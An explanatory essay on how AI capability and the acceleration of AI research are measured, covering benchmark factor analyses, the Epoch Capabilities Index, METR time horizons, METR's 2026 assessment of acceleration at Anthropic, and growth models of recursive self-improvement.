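In 2025, Epoch AI analyzed models' benchmark scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captures about half the variance. Models score high on the second component, which is only borderline significant, if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness" in the title. Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models,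 which may make the data look tidier than they are.

Two studies from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance for 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks, and treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he subtracted from each score the part that the model's release date would predict, the share fell to 77%, so general progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

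| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

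These percentages are not directly comparable, because for equally correlated tests, the first component explains a larger share of the variance when there are fewer of them. If every correlation were 0.5, the first component would explain 60% of the variance across five tests but only 52% across 27.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. But the 64% comes from four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

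His other evidence is that once he removes the general factor, the remaining differences between models correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. Most of this is a result of the subtraction, because each model's remaining scores on five almost equally weighted tests must add up to nearly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. But competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), so there may be two real groups of skills under the general factor.

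### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark results. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and anything that raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and companies work on each one separately because customers want them all.

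Epoch takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. That profile dates from 2025. A later improvement in mathematics wouldn't settle the question, because it could come from general progress or from training aimed at mathematics.

Model size might also explain the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Size would then account for about 29% of the variation in the factor, with the steepest gains below 10 billion parameters. This doesn't rule out a real general ability. Extra parameters might improve one mechanism that many tasks use, or they might store more facts about every subject.

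Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. If two subjects appear together in that text, a model that learns more of it will improve at both, even if they require different skills. We can't tell from scores alone whether a model improved at both for this reason or because both rely on a shared mechanism.

The choice of benchmarks matters too, but it probably doesn't explain all of the correlation. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Similar questions can explain the first figure more easily than the second. Still, all the categories reflect what AI companies and their customers care about. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for, though outsiders can't easily tell what a model has already seen.

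A deep world would make an intelligence explosion easier. A discovery that improved models at mathematics would also make them better AI researchers, and they could use that skill to look for the next discovery. In a contingent world, someone would have to create training material for each research skill. AI systems might do this themselves, so an explosion would still be possible. But a skill that nobody knew how to train, such as choosing research questions, could slow the whole process.

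### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI publishes a score for the general dimension, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the way examiners estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

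This is a logistic function, which rises in an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. Applied to a single question, it gives the chance of success. With a slope of 1, the results are:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 to 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |

A steeper slope means that scores climb faster as capability rises. This happens when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.

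Researchers can't observe capability or difficulty directly, so they use a computer to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores they have collected. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose both benchmarks here have a slope of 1:

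| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | Not tested |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | Not tested | 50% |

Model B is 1 unit above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 2 units apart. Model A is 2 units above the easy benchmark and model C is level with the hard one, so A and C are equally capable according to the formula.

The predictions depend on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave them unchanged. So would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, and researchers have to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude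 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

The formula implies that a model with higher capability should do better on every benchmark, but real models sometimes don't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, where Gemini models did better. Still, the single number is a good approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

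The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. A general index also includes skills that hardly matter for recursive self-improvement, such as interpreting videos. Epoch publishes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but none measures skill at AI research as a whole.

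### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI calls the index linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal increases multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is about 2.7 per unit when the slope is 1.

It is harder to say whether multiplying the odds by the same amount always means the same gain in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that going from a 50% to a 73% to an 88% chance of outscoring someone on a mathematics test isn't the same as gaining one unit of mathematical ability and then another, and that the index's intervals come from modeling assumptions.

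Ho and colleagues ran a check that supports the objection. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On the straight line, equal steps add the same number of percentage points instead of multiplying the odds. It fitted the scores about as well, so we can't tell from the scores which version has the right steps.

People's impressions of progress can differ from the index. It puts the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later advance felt smaller because many notable models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that their estimates for older models are less reliable.

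The best models' scores rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues' conversion implies that the same progress multiplied time horizons by about 7.6 each year. So a steady rise in the index doesn't rule out exponential growth in another measure.

A sudden change in speed is easier to interpret than a gradual one. Ho and colleagues found that progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Any smooth rescaling of the index would multiply the rates just before and just after the change by the same factor, so the ratio between them would still be about two. But a rescaling can make a gradual acceleration disappear by straightening the curve.

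An index could therefore help reveal a jump in the pace of progress after a company automated its research, and Anthropic tracks its own models with a version of it. But Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration raises many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its score on human abilities instead of correlations among models. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

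| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A checklist can show a gap that a factor analysis would miss. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so comparing them would reveal nothing about that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps with workarounds, such as giving a model an enormous working memory to make up for its inability to keep learning.

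The total depends heavily on the weights. If storing memories counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are one option among many, and that a system with a total of 90% could still have amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes GPT-5's total as 58% but objects to averaging the ability scores, because a strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would avoid this. But it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of 0, because each scores 0 on at least one ability, and so would show none of the progress between them.

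*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the ones its model is good at. But only the theory of human abilities is independent of the dispute about AI, and researchers chose the tests and weights for machines later. The abilities can also be grouped differently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten to two broad dimensions and leaves vision and hearing out of both.

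A score that stops at 100% can't show how far a machine has gone beyond a well-educated adult, so it couldn't track an intelligence explosion for long. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "recursive AI" as AI that can independently carry out all of AI research and development to create markedly better systems. They say some milestones of this kind may come before AGI. A system could score below 100% because it has no sense of rhythm, one of the abilities under hearing, and still be able to design its successor.

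### Does intelligence come in amounts?

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2 December 2026) argues that nobody has justified talking about amounts of intelligence at all. Among others, it criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence". That phrase makes sense only if equal steps on some scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a quantity must have an additive structure, in which larger amounts consist of smaller ones. Two one-meter planks laid end to end, for instance, are as long as a two-meter plank. Whether an attribute has this structure is a scientific question, and Michell accused psychologists of building tests before answering it. An IQ score shows how far someone is from a group's average, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence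 as a score of 70.

Brock compares this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Brock's objection is a good warning against inferring amounts from a ranking, but it doesn't show that the thing ranked doesn't come in amounts. We know that diamond is about four times as hard as corundum because people found another way to measure hardness. Nobody has yet done the same for general capability. The objection therefore holds against Epoch's suggestion that equal steps in the index are equally impressive, and against anyone who extrapolates a line of "intelligence" to predict what future machines will do.

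This objection is weaker against using the index to rank models or predict their scores. If the index predicts that a model will score 73% on a new benchmark and the model scores 20%, the index is wrong, whether or not intelligence is a quantity. If such predictions are usually accurate, the index is useful even without an additive structure.

Some claims about the speed of progress also remain defensible, because they rely on the index only to identify models that are about equally capable. Researchers can then compare the computing power used to train each model, which adds up in the way Michell requires. Ho and colleagues tried this by grouping models with similar scores and tracking the least computing power used to train a model in each group. In the median group, that minimum fell about tenfold a year. But each group contained few models, the estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold,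 and Ho and colleagues consider the method quite unreliable.

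## METR's measurement of faster AI research at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up AI research, an AI company's models should be improving faster than before. Researchers can check this without defining intelligence. They need a consistent record of what the company's models could do, and enough other information to tell whether AI or something else changed the pace. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, made the fullest attempt so far in late 2026, when Anthropic let METR staff study the company from the inside.

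### Eleven weeks of access

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary published the next day, reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including data on unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems.

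Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's central conclusion or tell how much another reader of the same evidence might have disagreed with it.

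METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### How much faster

The public case rests largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

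| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgment draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index. It applies only to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, mentions some disagreement within METR's team and quotes the team's conclusion that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

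METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Understating earlier progress would inflate the ratio. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart, puts the index's recent rise at about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 therefore implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If the earlier rate was actually 21 points, recent progress is only 1.4 times as fast.

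The forum post also raises the possibility of a one-time jump in scores. Claude Mythos belonged to a new family of larger models and scored much higher than its predecessors. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year from steady work, plus another 14 points in one year from moving to a larger model. A line drawn through that year will have nearly twice the usual slope, even though the company's research is no faster and the next year will bring 15 points again. dprkay concludes that the data rule out a jump alone but fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for the jump alone. The evidence against it comes from the scores of unreleased models, which METR could publish.

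"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index has represented about the same amount of progress throughout. METR compares an average over nineteen months with an average over the following year, when scores were higher. If each later point represented half as much progress as each earlier one, there would be no acceleration. The index alone cannot rule this out. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to detect.

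### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The published part of its reasoning relies partly on ruling out faster growth in training compute. More compute usually makes a better model, but companies were already increasing it rapidly during the earlier period, so it could explain a faster rise in the index only if it had grown faster than before. METR is confident that it didn't. METR's interviews and the company's internal figures on AI use suggested that AI assistance was the main cause. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year.

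Even with training compute ruled out, the speedup could still have come from more staff, more chips for experiments, or a good idea that made a whole series of improvements easy. METR saw data on staffing and algorithms, but it couldn't publish figures for how much AI had contributed to each stage of training a model. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw the evidence, and readers can't reconstruct it.

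METR's estimate is also easy to misread. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project get the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Across the values that METR said wouldn't surprise it, the multiplier ranges from 1.2 to 2.1.

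People are still running the research in all these cases. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. This counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's inclusive sense, but not yet in Anthropic's.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

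Before this study, METR was best known for the 50% time horizon, which measures AI ability in terms of how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then have AI systems attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

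For an invented system, the curve might look like this:

| Time a skilled person needs | AI's chance of success | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

This system has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. Four hours is how long a person would need for the task, though the AI might finish it in ten minutes.

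Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The doubling time for task length across the industry fell from about seven months to about four. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* links this change, which started in 2024, to the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

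Hours are a cardinal scale for the people doing the tasks, but equal multiples of human time needn't be equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming equal steps. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each multiple of the time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

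The three Claude models fit this pattern. Their time horizons grew about 22-fold in the first year, when they were crossing the flat stretch, and eightfold in the second. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore have come from the scale. Three models are too few to settle this, but they illustrate why a faster-growing time horizon doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, a model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. So the chart shows how fast horizons are growing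 more reliably than how long they are. The growth rate might also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that by March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human times for many of those. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range of the data, so small changes in the assumptions change the estimate a lot.

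METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure", reports on public models. It includes time horizons and a modeled index that METR calls MCI. Adding longer tasks solves the saturation problem, but it is expensive. Timing three experts on a 200-hour task means paying for 600 hours of expert work, and more if any of them fail.

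Models have trouble with tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had them scored by its researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued for judging AI by power instead of intelligence, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

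Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a score of zero is evidence against full automation soon. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because a test that every model fails can't distinguish a nearly useful model from a hopeless one. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration, and the three measures on which it found any were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results.

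### Code, surveys and other stand-ins

AI companies have easier ways to track their own acceleration, and Anthropic published several in *When AI builds itself*. The most quoted measure is the amount of code merged per day, which for the typical Anthropic engineer was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality.

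There is a more basic reason why eight times as much code needn't mean eight times as much progress, which is that researchers also have to think, read results and talk to one another. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding. A standard economic model for work that needs two ingredients is then

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that code can replace some of the other work, for example by letting a researcher test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If code can't replace any of it, researchers' output would at most double even if writing code took no time, because they would get back only the half of their time that they spent on coding. They could use at most twice as much code, so most of an eightfold increase would go unused.

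Some of it probably is waste. AI often takes more lines than a person would to do the same thing, and people ask it for tools and tests they would never have bothered to write. A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power. If researchers' work and computing power matter equally and computing power stays fixed, we have to take the square root again:

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researchers' output | Laboratory's progress |
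|---|---|---|---|
| All as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Twice as many lines for the same function | 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| The same, and half of what remains is worthless | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to one about as large as METR's estimate. The top row agrees with the 1.7 derived from METR's figures partly by luck, because nobody has measured how much code, other work and computing power each contribute to AI research.

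The share of code written by AI is an even worse measure. Claude's share at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. If people spent half their time coding and AI does 80% of that work without taking any of their time, they save 40% of their time and can do about 1.7 times as much. If checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing it would have, they save only 20% and can do 1.25 times as much, even though the AI's share is the same. The share also can't go above 100%, so it will stop showing progress at about the point where full automation becomes a serious possibility.

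Surveys at least address the right question. In March 2026, 130 employees in Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Caution is warranted because METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objected that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, since the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

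METR knew from its own work how wrong such impressions can be. In a trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a repeat of the trial. Many developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how long any one task had taken.

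Tests of specific research skills avoid some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. This measure has a clear unit and relates directly to building AI, but the model doesn't have to choose the goal or how to score it.

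Anthropic also tried to test judgment, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful direction. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the proposal with the researcher's actual next step. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. As Anthropic acknowledges, the test included only moments when people had chosen badly, so a score of 50% doesn't mean a model matches a human researcher. The rise from one model to the next is more informative than either score, provided that the Claude judge doesn't favor suggestions from newer Claude models.

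### What the "self" is

The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio thinks the whole discussion misdescribes what is improving. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. An automated loop needs some signal to replace human judgment about what counts as better, such as a test that a program passes or fails. Developers train models on that kind of signal, so it makes sense that models do well on tasks a computer can grade. It doesn't follow that they are gaining whatever else they would need to improve themselves.

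He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model, with the same training, will tend to pick the same tasks and repeat the same ideas until the signal turns to noise. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. The papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they failed badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognizing when to start again.

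This is a strong objection to the idea that Anthropic could now do without its researchers. It doesn't weaken METR's estimate much, because METR studied a company in which people chose the questions and AI did a growing share of the rest, not a closed loop. If "self-improvement" must have a "self", it is Anthropic, including its staff and chips. The company can improve faster than before even if none of its models could improve anything alone.

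Anthropic's essay answers the same objection by saying that breakthroughs are rare. It argues that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if AI never acquires good research judgment, the company expects "compounding acceleration" as each person directs more and more work. That expectation goes too far, because choosing directions would become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Once AI was doing everything else almost instantly, improving it further wouldn't speed up research until it could help choose directions. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI will learn research judgment through training, as it has learned other skills. Judging by METR's failed evaluations, it hasn't yet, though Claude's results on the 129 moments suggest that it might.

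### From one doubling to the next

Others took the report as a sign that an intelligence explosion is close. Mowshowitz wrote that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he saw no obvious obstacle to it. He was mainly surprised that others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts many people in the field follow, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

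The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds more. They are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, but they had since moved their forecasts to later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Lifland and colleagues use this term for roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. After METR's report, they all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

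It is reasonable to update on METR's result, which hardly anyone had predicted, but METR measured a single increase in pace, and an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep increasing. If Anthropic's index went from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 29 because AI took over the easier half of the work, it might gain another 29 next year. If better models keep making the research faster, it might gain 58. The data up to October 2026 are consistent with both explanations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes superintelligence within a year conditional on the acceleration compounding.

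METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. Repeating the assessment in a year would be more convincing than any argument about bottlenecks, because a third growth rate would show whether growth had kept accelerating or settled at the second rate.

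### Anthropic's own threshold

It matters to Anthropic whether the number is above or below two because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI.

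In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

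The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, and METR didn't measure quite what the threshold describes. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress, which could be slower if judgment lags behind. The baselines also differ. AI was already helping a little with research by October 2025, so progress in METR's comparison period may have been faster than it would have been without AI, in which case METR's ratio understates the total effect.

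Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a securities filing that same week, before its shares went on sale, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, whether Anthropic has met the threshold can depend on forecasts. An outsider can eventually check how fast models have been improving, even if that takes eleven weeks inside the company, but METR could not publish the forecasts it saw for Anthropic's next models.

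## Ord's analysis: what a model of self-improvement measures

The doubling that METR reported could be a single step or the first of many. To work out which is more likely, researchers use equations in which the ability of AI systems affects how fast that ability grows. Ord examines the most common of these equations. He finds that it usually describes something other than intelligence, and that it makes unlimited growth look easier than it is.

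### The standard equation

The equation is

growth of A per year = k × A^r

A is some measure of AI capability, k sets the overall speed, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its growth, so A grows exponentially, as in Bostrom's equation with constant recalcitrance. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its growth. Small differences in r lead to very different futures, even when A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year in every case:

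| Years | A when r = 0.7 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 12 | 102 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 6.6 | 9.9 | 27 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 21 | 148 | No value |

When r is 1.3, A passes every finite level within 1 / (0.3 × 0.5), or about 6.7, years of the start. Its graph has a vertical asymptote at that time, and Ord calls this singular growth. When r is 0.7, A keeps growing but stays finite at every date, and its percentage growth rate gradually falls.

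Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. An equation with an asymptote can still accurately describe much of a rise before some limit slows it, just as exponential growth can describe the start of an epidemic.

The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth of A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A lowers its growth rate by about a quarter when the number of researchers stays the same.

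Jones had human researchers in mind. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A is its computing efficiency, meaning how much research work a given chip can do. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the supply of labor is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth of A per year = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the standard equation with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Better AI supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7.

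Researchers often report the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the published estimates and adds its own:

| Kind of software | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
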